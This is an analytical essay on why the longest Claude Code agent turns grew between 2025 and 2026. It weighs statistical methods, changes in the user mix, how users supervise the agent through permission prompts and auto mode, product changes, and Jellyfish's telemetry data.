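In *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied page load times for LinkedIn members. People with slow devices or connections tend to have many slow page loads, and treating every load as independent understated a percentile's error by a median of 74%, so the true error was typically almost four times the calculated one. The standard remedy is to repeatedly draw members at random, keeping all of each member's page loads together, and measure how much the percentile varies between draws. For agents, the analyst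 would draw users and keep all their turns together.

Resampling whole users works poorly when there are few of them. In simulations by Deng and colleagues with 100 users and a heavy-tailed distribution, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true 95th percentile only 86% of the time. The logs of Zhu and colleagues contain about 39,000 requests from only 43 people. A 99.9th percentile would depend on the longest 39 requests, and one developer with a slow test suite could supply most of them.

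### Following the same people

An analyst can remove the effect of newcomers by following a fixed group, such as every account active in September. In the dilution example, the 99.9th percentile for established users would stay at 45 minutes while the overall one fell to 24. The analyst would need account identifiers that persist from month to month and enough turns from the chosen accounts to keep the sampling error small.

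The percentile can also rise, less obviously, when people leave the product. Suppose delegated jobs are 0.23% of the September group's turns, and people who never delegate make half of all the group's turns. If those people all quit by January, the delegated share doubles to 0.46% and the percentile rises from 25 minutes to 46, even though everyone who stayed uses the product as before. The analyst can avoid this by including only people active in both months. But as Deng and colleagues note, heavy users are more likely to appear in both periods, so the result describes committed users better than it describes everyone.

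Even when the analyst follows the same people, their shares of the turns can change. If those who ask quick questions start asking twice as many, long jobs become a smaller share of all turns, just as they would if newcomers asked the extra questions. The analyst can correct for this by weighting turns so that each person has the same total weight every month. The percentile then describes a fixed group of people, even if some of them start taking more turns.

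As with Anthropic's own staff, we can't tell from a fixed group's figures whether a change comes from growing experience or better models. Comparing people at the same stage, such as users in their third month in October with users in their third month in January, partly solves this. Both groups have had similar time to learn the product but are using different models. However, the groups may also contain different kinds of people, since early adopters are often keener to experiment.

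### Reweighting to a constant population

Reweighting keeps every record in the data but changes how much each one counts. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, used it to estimate what American wages would have been in 1988 if workers' characteristics had stayed as they were in 1979. In one group of men with similar education and experience, the share in unions had fallen from 47% to 35%. To restore the 1979 mix, each union member's 1988 record counts 0.47/0.35 = 1.34 times, and each non-member's counts 0.53/0.65 = 0.82 times. The reweighted wages were generally higher than the actual ones, though the difference shrank among the best-paid men.

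The same method works for turn lengths. In another invented case, experienced users make half of all turns in October and delegate 0.8% of them, while new users make the other half and delegate 0.1%. By January, new users have flooded in and experienced users make only a quarter of the turns, but they now delegate 1.2% of them. New users still delegate 0.1%. With a mean job length of 30 minutes throughout, the results are:

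| | Delegated share of turns | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| October | 0.45% | 45 min |
| January as recorded | 0.375% | 40 min |
| January with October's mix of users | 0.65% | 56 min |

To produce the last row, the analyst counts each January turn by an experienced user as two turns and each January turn by a new user as two-thirds of a turn. The recorded percentile fell by five minutes, but it would have risen by 11 minutes if the mix of users had stayed the same. The change in the mix therefore lowered it by 16 minutes.

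Reweighting requires a record of each turn in both months, including its length and every characteristic the analyst wants to hold constant, such as the user's experience or the type of task. Every group in the earlier month must also appear in the later one. If all the hobbyists have left by January, there are no hobbyist turns to reweight. If only a few remain, each of their turns gets a large weight, which makes the percentile much noisier.

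DiNardo and colleagues point out two further limitations of their method. It assumes that changing the mix doesn't change how each group behaves. An influx of new users, for example, might slow the service and lengthen everyone's turns, and reweighting would count that as a change in behaviour. The results also depend on the order in which the analyst adjusts for factors. If experienced users also bring larger tasks, adjusting for experience before task type can attribute more of the change to experience than adjusting for task type first.

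### Dividing the change among several causes

*Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2009) provides a way to estimate how much each characteristic contributed to a change in a percentile. It estimates the effect of slightly increasing a group's share by taking the group's chance of exceeding the percentile, subtracting the chance for the rest, and dividing by the density of the whole distribution at that percentile.

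In the original example, 43% of delegated jobs run longer than the starting 99.9th percentile of 25 minutes, and no ordinary turns do. The density of turns at 25 minutes is 0.001/30 per minute. Dividing 0.43 by this density shows that the percentile rises by 1.3 minutes for each 0.01 percentage points added to the delegated jobs' share of turns. Recalculating the percentile after the share rises from 0.23% to 0.24% gives almost exactly the same increase.

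The estimate is reliable only for small changes. For the full increase from 0.23% to 0.45%, it predicts a rise of 29 minutes, but the actual rise is 20. The straight-line estimate is too high because it assumes that each additional delegated job has the same effect, when the effect shrinks as these jobs become more common. For large changes, an analyst can use reweighting to separate the effect of the mix from the effect of behaviour, and then divide each part among individual characteristics.

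Firpo and colleagues use a regression to estimate the effects of several characteristics at once. The analyst marks each turn as above or below the percentile, rescales that mark by the density of turn lengths at that percentile, and estimates how the result varies with characteristics such as the user's experience, the type of task and the model. This requires data on all those characteristics for each turn, plus a good estimate of the density among the longest turns, where Deng and colleagues found such estimates least reliable. A company could run the regression internally and publish only the estimated effects, without releasing transcripts.

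Neither reweighting nor regression shows why the mix changed. If people delegate twice as many jobs because a new model is better, an analyst who holds the share of delegated jobs constant will remove part of the model's effect. It is safer to hold constant what was fixed before the model's release, such as a user's sign-up date or earlier habits, and to let the choice of tasks vary.

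## Experienced users in Claude Code and the work they hand over

Anthropic's February study shows that experienced Claude Code users supervise the agent differently from beginners, as we would expect if the longest turns grew because people came to trust it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, and the share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

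The people who approve everything in advance also interrupt the agent most often. Anthropic attributes this to a different way of supervising. A beginner vets each command before it runs, so she rarely needs to stop the agent midway. In the invoice fix, she would read the edit to the date filter and then allow it. An experienced user lets the edits go through and stops the agent after noticing that it has opened the wrong file. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and on this basis argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

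### Who reaches 750 sessions

The curves cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared 152 days later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. The curves therefore start with every user but end with only extremely heavy ones, who may have differed from the rest since their first session.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a quarter of newcomers auto-approve half their sessions, the rest auto-approve a tenth of theirs, and nobody ever changes their habits. The overall rate among newcomers is 20%. If 12% of the first group and 1% of the second reach 750 sessions, the first group makes up 80% of those who remain, and the combined rate is 42%. That rise matches Anthropic's curve almost exactly, though nobody in the example has learned to trust Claude Code more. The curve would also be smooth, because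 people drop out a few at a time.

Evidence from Microsoft suggests that people who keep using a coding agent differ from those who stop even before they first try it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, had records of engineers' work from before the company introduced Copilot CLI, a tool similar to Claude Code. They counted an engineer as retained if she used it on at least five of the 14 days beginning with her first use. The engineers who had submitted the most code changes before the rollout were more likely to stay. The odds of staying were also 66% higher if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager used the tool. Earlier use of Copilot inside a code editor was associated with slightly lower odds, so the people who stay aren't simply the keenest on AI. I expect selection to be stronger among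 people who reach 750 sessions, which is a much higher bar than two weeks.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its March Economic Index report on Claude.ai, its chat product. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task, and 4 after further controls for model, type of use and country. These controls make it unlikely that longer-term users simply bring easier tasks, but they don't account for people who gave up and left. Longer-term users were also less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task with a single instruction, and more likely to work through it with Claude step by step, so experience with Claude doesn't always go with more delegation.

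Some of the rise in auto-approve could also be a response to better models. Most accounts that reached 750 sessions presumably did so in 2026, after the release of Opus 4.5, while first sessions are spread over the whole period.

Anthropic could settle much of this by checking how often the accounts that reached 750 sessions used auto-approve in their first 50. A rate near 40% would mean these users arrived with the habit, and a rate near 20% would mean they changed. Separating the effect of experience from that of newer models would still require comparing users at the same stage in different months.

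### Trust, defaults and habit

Even if the same people did change their behavior over time, the change may not reflect growing trust. Step-by-step approval was the default, so a developer who would have liked auto-approve on her first day but took 40 sessions to find it looks in the data like someone whose confidence grew. Anthropic concedes that the default may explain part of the shift.

People may also turn off the prompts because they have stopped reading them, in which case they give up little supervision by switching to auto-approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early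 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), is consistent with this. Those who reported giving agents more autonomy also reported more often approving actions without close review. Reported autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities, which supports the idea that a change in who uses a product can change how its agents run. But these are self-reports, and a single survey can't show whether the developers' habits changed with experience.

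### Do more interruptions mean closer watching?

A longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. Suppose beginners and experienced users interrupt the agent equally often per minute of running, and beginners interrupt 5% of their turns. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long, they will interrupt about 9% of them without watching any more closely. The rise in interruptions would then be indirect evidence that experienced users have longer turns, but not that they oversee the agent better.

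In Anthropic's data, harder tasks are also interrupted more often, and experienced users may assign harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic mentions in a footnote. The study already classifies sessions by complexity, so comparing beginners and experienced users on tasks of similar complexity would test this explanation.

Many interruptions aren't corrections. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, 7% came because the user already had enough help, and another 7% came because the user wanted to take the next step personally. If the interruption rate doesn't count refused permission prompts, it also understates how often beginners step in. A beginner who refuses 3% of prompts, the average for all users, would refuse at least one in about 26% of turns that contain ten prompts.

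*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their agent logs. These early adopters interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. That is close to the rate for beginners in Anthropic's data. Individual developers could still have interrupted more as they learned, if newcomers kept joining and held the average steady. The developers pushed back far more often after a turn had ended. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Most of their supervision therefore happened between turns, too late to shorten the turn being corrected.

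A recent product change allows a better test of Anthropic's interpretation. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started without step-by-step approval. If beginners used to interrupt rarely because they were reviewing each command before it ran, those who have joined since then should interrupt more often than earlier beginners did on similar tasks.

### What experts get from each instruction

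The February study measures experience with the product, while Anthropic's June study measures how well the user understands the task. Claude read each transcript and rated the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong.

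Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. The gap appeared within every kind of work and at every level of task value.

The gap between novices and experts is smaller in a regression that holds constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up the expertise scale then goes with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures. Most of the raw difference in actions therefore comes from the factors the regression holds constant.

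Expertise alone doesn't explain the remaining 41%. The classifier rates users as more expert when they ask Claude to verify its work by running the tests, and that request also leads to more actions. The categories are also broad, so two sessions that both build something new at a similar estimated price can still differ greatly in size. On the other hand, if expertise is what lets users hand over bigger jobs successfully, holding task value constant removes part of the effect that matters for long turns.

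The June study also measured who makes the decisions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributed it to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. A long chain of work can thus follow either a precise brief from an expert or a loose one that leaves Claude to work out the plan. The loose brief involves much more autonomy, even if both runs last equally long.

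The tasks seem to have grown. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27% between October and April. It rose by about 43% for building work, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing code. All three rose by more than the average, so other work must have gained less or the mix must have shifted towards cheaper work. Anthropic considers the estimates too coarse to treat as literal dollar amounts and uses them mainly for comparisons.

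These data separate the effects of users from those of tasks better than the February curves do, but only at a given moment. The sample averages 1.7 sessions per person, far too few to show whether someone who was a novice in October was handing over larger jobs by April. The rise in value could come from the same people attempting more, new people bringing more valuable work, or models that made such work worth attempting.

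### How much of the rise could this explain?

Neither study reports the length of the longest turns by experience or expertise, so any estimate needs assumptions. The table starts from a 99.9th percentile of 25 minutes and uses the two tail shapes from the invented examples, a power law with α = 2 and an exponential with a mean of 30 minutes. Its estimates also depend on the assumptions that only auto-approved sessions produce very long turns and that a turn's length is proportional to its number of actions or the value of its task.

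| Change among users | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approved share doubles, from 20% to 40% | 35 min | 46 min |
| Auto-approved share rises from 20% to 25% | 28 min | 32 min |
| Every user moves up one level of expertise | 27 min | 27 min |
| Jobs become 13% more valuable | 28 min | 28 min |
| The last three changes together | 34 min | 39 min |

The doubling would require all users to behave like people with 750 sessions, which is implausible for a product gaining so many beginners. An increase to 25% is more realistic. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions in June 2026 started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, although some users had by then moved to a newer automatic mode. The 13% is about half of the seven-month rise in task value, because the longest turns peaked after only about three months.

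On these assumptions, changes in users and their tasks would account for about 50% to 70% of the 20-minute rise. That may be too high, because it assumes every user moved up a whole level of expertise in three months. Such a shift is unlikely, and it would have lengthened the median turn, which stayed flat. But a small group of heavy users could have produced the entire rise by starting to leave hour-long jobs running, with little change in the average auto-approve rate or task value.

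Comparisons between groups at least make a large effect of this kind believable. Among the developers studied by Baumann and colleagues, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, less than half the median for the product as a whole, yet the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) also found that heavy users of OpenAI's Codex ran longer and more complex tasks than occasional users. They argue that if only model capability mattered, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways.

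## How product changes lengthen or shorten recorded runs

The software around the model changes every few days. *Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) counted 385 versions of Claude Code and 5,132 entries in Anthropic's release notes between April 2025 and early September 2026. That is about five versions a week, so a seven-day average of turn length covers several versions at each point. If many of them lengthened turns slightly, the average would rise smoothly, just as it would if users were gradually coming to trust the agent.

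Product changes also tended to arrive with new models. On the day it released Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added checkpoints, which save the code before each change so that users can undo it. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* recommends them for "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". According to release notes from Anthropic (2026), Opus 4.5 came with a more thorough planning mode and new usage limits meant to give people room to try the model. Opus 4.6 came with teams of agents. A jump in run length at any of these launches could have come from the model or from the product changes.

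The release notes also weaken the argument that a better model should have made the line jump in November. Pro subscribers had to pay extra for Opus 4.5 until 3 December, nine days after its release, which would have made any increase more gradual.

### Changes since September 2025

The table lists changes, mostly from Anthropic's release notes, that could affect turn length. The last column shows each change's effect on wall-clock time, including waits for approval, if the user gives the agent the same job as before.

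| Date | Change to Claude Code | Effect on the same job |
|---|---|---|
| 29 Sep 2025 | Checkpoints | None |
| 15 Oct 2025 | Slow commands move to the background; Claude Code used to kill them | Often longer |
| 18 Oct 2025 | Tool for asking the user questions; more questions in plan mode | Shorter turns |
| 20 Oct 2025 | Optional sandbox for shell commands | Shorter |
| 6–10 Dec 2025 | Background agents; instant summarising of a full context | Shorter |
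| 12 Dec 2025 | Thinking on by default for Opus 4.5 | Longer |
| 7 Jan 2026 | Fewer permission prompts for complex commands | Shorter |
| 9 Jan 2026 | Time limit for hooks rises from 60 seconds to 10 minutes | Longer |
| 7 Feb 2026 | Fast mode | Shorter |
| 4 Mar 2026 | Medium effort by default for Opus 4.6 on some plans | Shorter |
| 7 Mar 2026 | Loops that repeat a prompt at intervals | Adds short turns |
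| 24 Mar 2026 | Auto mode | Shorter |
| 13–17 Apr 2026 | Time limits for stalled responses and subagents | Shorter |
| 14 Aug 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default on most individual and team plans | Shorter |
| 4 Nov 2026 | Subagents' shell commands move to the background after three minutes | Often shorter |

Most of these changes shorten the turn for a given job, including several that Anthropic promotes as letting the agent work longer. While the 99.9th percentile was rising, only two changes directly lengthened turns, the October change to slow commands and the December change to thinking. The new usage limits may also have affected turn length. Other product changes could have caused the rise only by leading people to hand over bigger jobs.

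### Permission prompts

A sandbox replaces approval of each command with fixed limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which the operating system lets commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. Claude Code can then run most commands without asking, and it notifies the user if one tries to access anything outside these limits.

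Claude Code's auto mode, which the software blog Gaugr dates to 24 March 2026, has a classifier review each tool call. It blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, and Claude then usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Suppose a job takes 30 minutes of active work and produces 25 permission prompts under the default settings. The developer answers each one in 12 seconds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, which would leave four of the 25 here.

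| Setting | Prompts | From message to summary | Average stretch of work between human inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25 | 35 min | 1 min 9 s |
| Sandbox | 4 | 30 min 48 s | 6 min |
| Automatic approval | 0 | 30 min | 30 min |

Automatic approval shortens the turn by five minutes if the turn is measured from message to summary. But Jellyfish Research defines a turn as a sequence of interactions "bounded by human input". If an approval counts as human input, automatic approval makes the average turn 26 times as long.

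The effect is greater if she leaves her desk. If she goes to lunch for an hour right after starting the job, the default version stops at the first prompt until she returns, and the job takes about 94 minutes in total. With automatic approval, the job still takes 30 minutes.

Fewer prompts can also lead to longer turns, because people may hand over work they wouldn't have left unattended before. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the default permissions "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's engineer reports that work across several code repositories used to stall on approvals and now runs uninterrupted. His wall-clock turns are now shorter if he gives the agent the same jobs as before, and longer only if he gives it extra work that takes more time than the waiting did.

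Auto mode came out too late to affect Anthropic's published series. The sandbox was available in time, but users had to turn it on, and Anthropic hasn't said how many did.

### Slow commands and stalled connections

Suppose a build takes 20 minutes and commands have a two-minute limit. Before October 2025, Claude Code would have killed the build at the limit, and the agent might have stopped and reported the failure. Under the new rule, the build continues in the background. If the agent waits for the result, the turn lasts at least 20 minutes.

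This product change seems the most likely to have directly lengthened the longest turns. It came about two weeks after the line's low point, and slow commands account for most of the tool time in the logs of Zhu and colleagues. But Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude Code used to kill commands, and some agents would have retried them, which also takes time.

Moving a command to the background shortens a turn if the agent would otherwise have waited for it. The agent can work on something else, or report that the command is still running and end the turn. The November 2026 change to subagents' commands probably often shortens turns this way, since those commands would otherwise have kept the subagent waiting for more than three minutes.

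The longer time limit for hooks could have lengthened turns considerably. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as a test suite after each edit. If a turn has four edits and the suite takes eight minutes, the old limit would have stopped each test run after one minute, adding four minutes to the turn. The new limit lets every run finish, adding 32. The limit changed on 9 January, around the line's peak, and the longest turns soon became slightly shorter. Either few long turns depended on slow hooks or something else outweighed the effect.

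Some recorded turns may have been long only because the software had hung. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), Claude Code could wait indefinitely for data until April 2026, when it began abandoning responses after five minutes without any. Four days later, subagents that stalled partway through a response began to fail after ten minutes. Anthropic's published series ended before these fixes, so it may include hung turns. If so, a later fall in the percentile could simply mean the software had become more reliable.

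### When the context fills up

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Opus 4.5 had a context window of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If each tool call and its result add 2,000 tokens, the window fills after about 100 calls.

Without a way to free up space, a long turn would have to stop there. Claude Code instead replaces the conversation with a summary and continues. If the summary takes up 20,000 tokens, the agent can make another 90 calls before Claude Code has to summarize again. This removes the fixed limit on the number of calls in a turn, although the agent may lose details and need to read some files again.

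Automatic summarising makes very long runs possible, but Claude Code already had it in April 2025, so it can't explain why these runs became more common after September 2025. The December change made summarising instant, which removed a pause from long turns. In March 2026, Anthropic made a context window of one million tokens the default for Opus 4.6 on its Max, Team and Enterprise plans. At 2,000 tokens a call, the first summary would come after about 500 calls.

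### The same work at a different speed

In a 40-minute turn, the model might spend 28 minutes generating text while the tools run for the other 12. Fast mode speeds up generation by up to 2.5 times. At that speed, generation takes 11.2 minutes and the turn falls to about 23 minutes, even though the same model writes the same text and runs the same commands.

The actual saving is often smaller because, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the feature mainly speeds up output, not the wait before each response begins. If the turn contains 100 responses and each starts after three seconds, five of the 28 minutes are waiting time that stays the same, and the turn takes about 26 minutes. The saving also shrinks when tools take up more of the turn. With the 60% share that Zhu and colleagues found, the 40-minute turn would fall to only about 30 minutes.

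If Fast Mode shortened every long turn by the same proportion, with a 40-minute turn taking 23, the 99.9th percentile would fall from 45 minutes to 26, almost back to its September level. Few users can have switched, though. Willison (2026) reports in *7th February 2026* that Fast Mode's regular price at launch was six times the normal price. If 5% of long turns used it, the percentile would fall by less than a minute, assuming that turns twice as long are a quarter as common.

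A company can also change how much text the model generates. With thinking on, the model works through a problem in writing before it acts. If that adds a quarter to the text in the 40-minute turn, the turn grows to 47 minutes. Anthropic made thinking the default for Opus 4.5 in mid-December, so some of what looks like a holiday peak could come from this setting. The lower default effort for Opus 4.6 in March would have shortened turns.

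### Four agents at once

Suppose a developer asks for four new pages on a website, and one agent takes 12 minutes to build each. Working alone, it finishes in 48 minutes.

If the agent starts four subagents instead, it spends three minutes writing their instructions. Each subagent takes 14 minutes, because it first has to read code that a single agent would have read once. The main agent then spends four minutes combining the results. The developer waits 21 minutes, less than half as long as before, but total agent work rises from 48 minutes to 63.

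| How the agents work | Recorded turns | Total agent work |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 48 min | 48 min |
| Four subagents while the main agent waits | 21 min | 63 min |
| Four subagents in the background | 3 min and 4 min | 63 min |

The case in the last row is possible because, since December 2025, background agents have been able to wake the main agent when they finish. The main agent's first turn ends once it has sent the instructions, and the subagents' messages start a second turn. A log that records only the main agent's turns would omit 56 minutes of work, while one that treats the whole job as a single turn would record 21 minutes.

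The gap can grow much wider. *Claude Code Digest* (pricci1, 2026) describes a command that divides a large code change among 5 to 30 background subagents. Thirty subagents working for 20 minutes each do ten hours of work in total.

### Loops and questions

A loop repeats a prompt at intervals, for example to check every five minutes whether a new version of a website has gone live. Over eight hours, that loop adds 96 short turns to the data if each check counts as a turn. If such checks made up 10% of all turns, they would lower the 99.9th percentile from 45 minutes to about 43 under the same tail rule.

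If the whole loop counts as one run, that run lasts eight hours. If just one run in 2,000 were such a loop, the percentile would rise from 45 to about 64 minutes. Anthropic introduced loops after its published series ended, so they mainly affect comparisons with later data.

Planning modes can split a job into two turns, as a question to the user does. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes a plan, then waits for approval before editing anything.

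Anthropic found that about 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The October change that led Claude to ask more questions in plan mode should therefore have shortened some of the longest turns, which makes the rise in their length over the following months slightly more impressive.

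### When only the records change

A new rule for when a turn ends can create a trend in turn length even if the agent and its users don't change. Suppose 2% of turns end with a question to the user, and users take more than 45 minutes to answer one in 20 of those questions. If the company starts counting the question, the wait and the work that follows as one turn, the share of turns longer than 45 minutes doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the 99.9th percentile rises from 45 minutes to roughly 64.

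Including automated runs could have a similar effect. If headless runs are 1% of all turns and 5% of them last more than 45 minutes, adding them to the interactive data raises the percentile from 45 minutes to about 55. The boundary between interactive and headless runs can also shift by accident. Headless runs started inside another session on a customer's own machines used to share that session's identifier and transcript. They now have their own by default, though Anthropic added a setting in early November 2026 that restores the earlier behavior. An analyst who groups records by session could therefore see long stretches move from interactive sessions to headless use.

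The software sometimes records the wrong relationship between agents, or records nothing. In May 2026, pricci1 reported a fix that places subagents' records under the agent that started them. An analyst who counted every top-level record as a run would have counted fewer runs after the fix. A month earlier, Anthropic fixed a bug in which a privacy setting in one project permanently turned off usage metrics for every project on the same machine. If the affected developers worked differently from others, adding their data back would have changed the percentile.

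A time limit in the log caps the length of recorded turns. If the logging system closes every turn after 60 minutes, the 99.9th percentile can't exceed 60 minutes. Raising the limit to three hours can make that percentile jump, even if people were already running two-hour turns.

Analysts can detect many of these problems by comparing turn length with the number of tool calls and the amount of text generated. If turns suddenly get longer when a new version comes out, but total tool calls and text per user stay the same, the way turns are recorded has probably changed. A single logging change doesn't look like the cause of the rise in Anthropic's data, because the rise took more than three months and Claude Code normally updates itself. Several smaller changes could still have contributed.

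### What a controlled test would look like

Anthropic hasn't published a controlled measurement of how any of these features changed run length. The 84% reduction in prompts comes closest, but Anthropic describes no comparison group, and the figure doesn't show whether people then handed over longer jobs. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but those users chose auto mode and may already have been more productive. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers compared auto mode with human reviewers, but it measured how many dangerous commands each caught, not run length.

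The August change of default created a rough natural experiment, because new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode while Enterprise customers still had to choose it. If the 99.9th percentile rose by ten minutes on Team plans and four on Enterprise plans, the extra six minutes would be an estimate of the new default's effect. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because Enterprise customers are larger organisations with their own rules. Anthropic also planned to extend the default to Enterprise customers within about a month, which left little time for a comparison.

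A staged rollout with random assignment would be much better. Anthropic already releases some features gradually and uses feature flags, which let it switch a feature on or off for particular accounts. To test auto mode, for example, it could turn the feature on by default for a random half of eligible accounts and do the same for the other half eight weeks later. Members of a team should get the same version, since they share settings and copy one another's habits. A new model released during the test would reach both halves, so it wouldn't bias the comparison.

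The analysis should include everyone assigned to each half, even those who change the setting, because comparing only people who kept the feature would reintroduce self-selection. Anthropic would need to record wall-clock time, active time, permission prompts and the total work of all subagents, using the same definition of a turn throughout. It should also count long turns per account, since extra short turns can lower the percentile.

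The test would have to be large. If each half had a million turns and, as in the earlier example, each user with any extremely long turns had 16 of them, the difference between the two percentiles would have a typical error of about five minutes. The test could then detect a change of 20 minutes but not one of three minutes. With 25 million turns in each half, the error would fall to about one minute.

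Testing features one at a time would miss their combined effect. Anthropic could also keep a small random group on the old defaults for six months while giving it the same models and security fixes as everyone else. Comparing this group's longest turns with other users' would show how much the new defaults had changed them overall.

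## Jellyfish's company data: long turns split by model

The closest outside counterpart to Anthropic's figure comes from a Jellyfish study, which also splits the longest turns by model. Tomas Pardinas of Jellyfish Research published it on 7 May 2026. Jellyfish sells software that managers use to track engineers' output and AI spending, so it benefits if managers believe long agent runs are worth measuring.

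Jellyfish reports a sample of more than 18 million Claude Code turns from its client companies' telemetry. If a client has also connected GitHub, where many companies store their code, Jellyfish matches the turns to the code changes they produced.

The median turn lasted one minute. The 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94, about twice Anthropic's figure. The difference can't be due to chance, because about 18,000 turns lasted longer than 94 minutes.

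### Turns counted by the minute

By default, Claude Code's telemetry sends measurements every 60 seconds and records keyboard activity separately from agent activity. Jellyfish Research uses this to divide each session into minutes. A turn starts with the first minute of agent activity after a minute of user activity, and it lasts until the user does something again or the session ends. Its length is the time between its first and last minutes, plus one minute, so no turn can be shorter than a minute. The median turn is one minute, but it would be one minute even if the typical turn took ten seconds, so it can't be used to check Anthropic's figure of 45 seconds.

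The two companies' definitions can give very different results for the same work. The second row assumes that approving a command counts as keyboard activity, and the third assumes that the agent stops after each check.

| What happens | Anthropic's definition | Jellyfish's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A 45-second fix | 45 s | 1 or 2 min |
| A 40-minute job, with approvals in the 10th and 25th minutes | One turn of 40 min | Turns of 9, 14 and 15 min |
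| A check every ten minutes for eight hours, with nobody typing | 48 short turns | One turn of 7 h 51 min |

Jellyfish Research doesn't explain how it treats a minute in which both the user and the agent were active. Read literally, its definition omits any turn that finishes in the same minute as its prompt, because no minute of agent activity follows. That would remove many quick turns and raise every percentile. If a third of all turns were missing, restoring them would lower the 99.9th percentile from 94 minutes to between 75 and 82, depending on the shape of the distribution's tail.

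### Why 94 minutes needn't contradict 45

Turns longer than 45 minutes made up roughly 0.4% to 0.5% of Jellyfish's records, compared with 0.1% of Anthropic's in early January. A difference in users could explain the whole gap, since turns of about that length were ten times as common among the 43 developers Zhu and colleagues studied as in Claude Code overall. Jellyfish's records come from companies with engineering teams, so they contain few of the hobbyists and casual users whose short turns lower Anthropic's figure.

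Jellyfish's data are also a few months newer, and its heaviest users were using Claude Code much more by then. Jellyfish reports that the 90th percentile of weekly tokens per user rose from 50 million to 170 million after the start of 2026, while the median stayed flat. This doesn't show that turns got longer, because about 96% of all tokens came from the agent rereading stored context, which can grow without the agent working any longer.

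Some of the 94-minute turns may have been headless runs, which Anthropic's figure leaves out. Jellyfish Research describes some of its results as covering interactive turns, but it also says that its data don't directly show how a session was launched and that it hasn't tried to infer this. Anthropic documents a telemetry field that records this, but it is off by default. If clients turned it on, Jellyfish could calculate the percentile for interactive turns alone.

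Finally, Jellyfish's turn lengths include some gaps when the agent was inactive. If a scheduled task restarts the agent before the user replies, the gap counts as part of the turn. Otherwise, the wait for the user's next message probably isn't counted, since people often take several minutes to reply and the 95th percentile turn length is only eight minutes.

### A three-hour build and a ten-minute timer

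Jellyfish Research examined a small sample of turns from the top 0.1% and described two odd ones. In one, the agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. In the other, a scheduled job, which Jellyfish Research compares to a bot, ran every ten minutes and produced no output.

Jellyfish also counts active minutes, those with at least one sign of agent activity. Over eight hours, the scheduled job would have about 48 active minutes instead of 471, but this count might not help with the build. Claude Code's telemetry treats a running tool as agent activity, so if the agent waited by running a command that lasted until the build finished, all three hours would count as active.

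We can't tell how common such turns are. If half of the turns above 94 minutes were like these two and would otherwise have been short, removing them would lower the 99.9th percentile to between 65 and 74 minutes. Jellyfish Research left out bot-like turns when it studied what long runs build, but it doesn't mention removing them from the percentiles.

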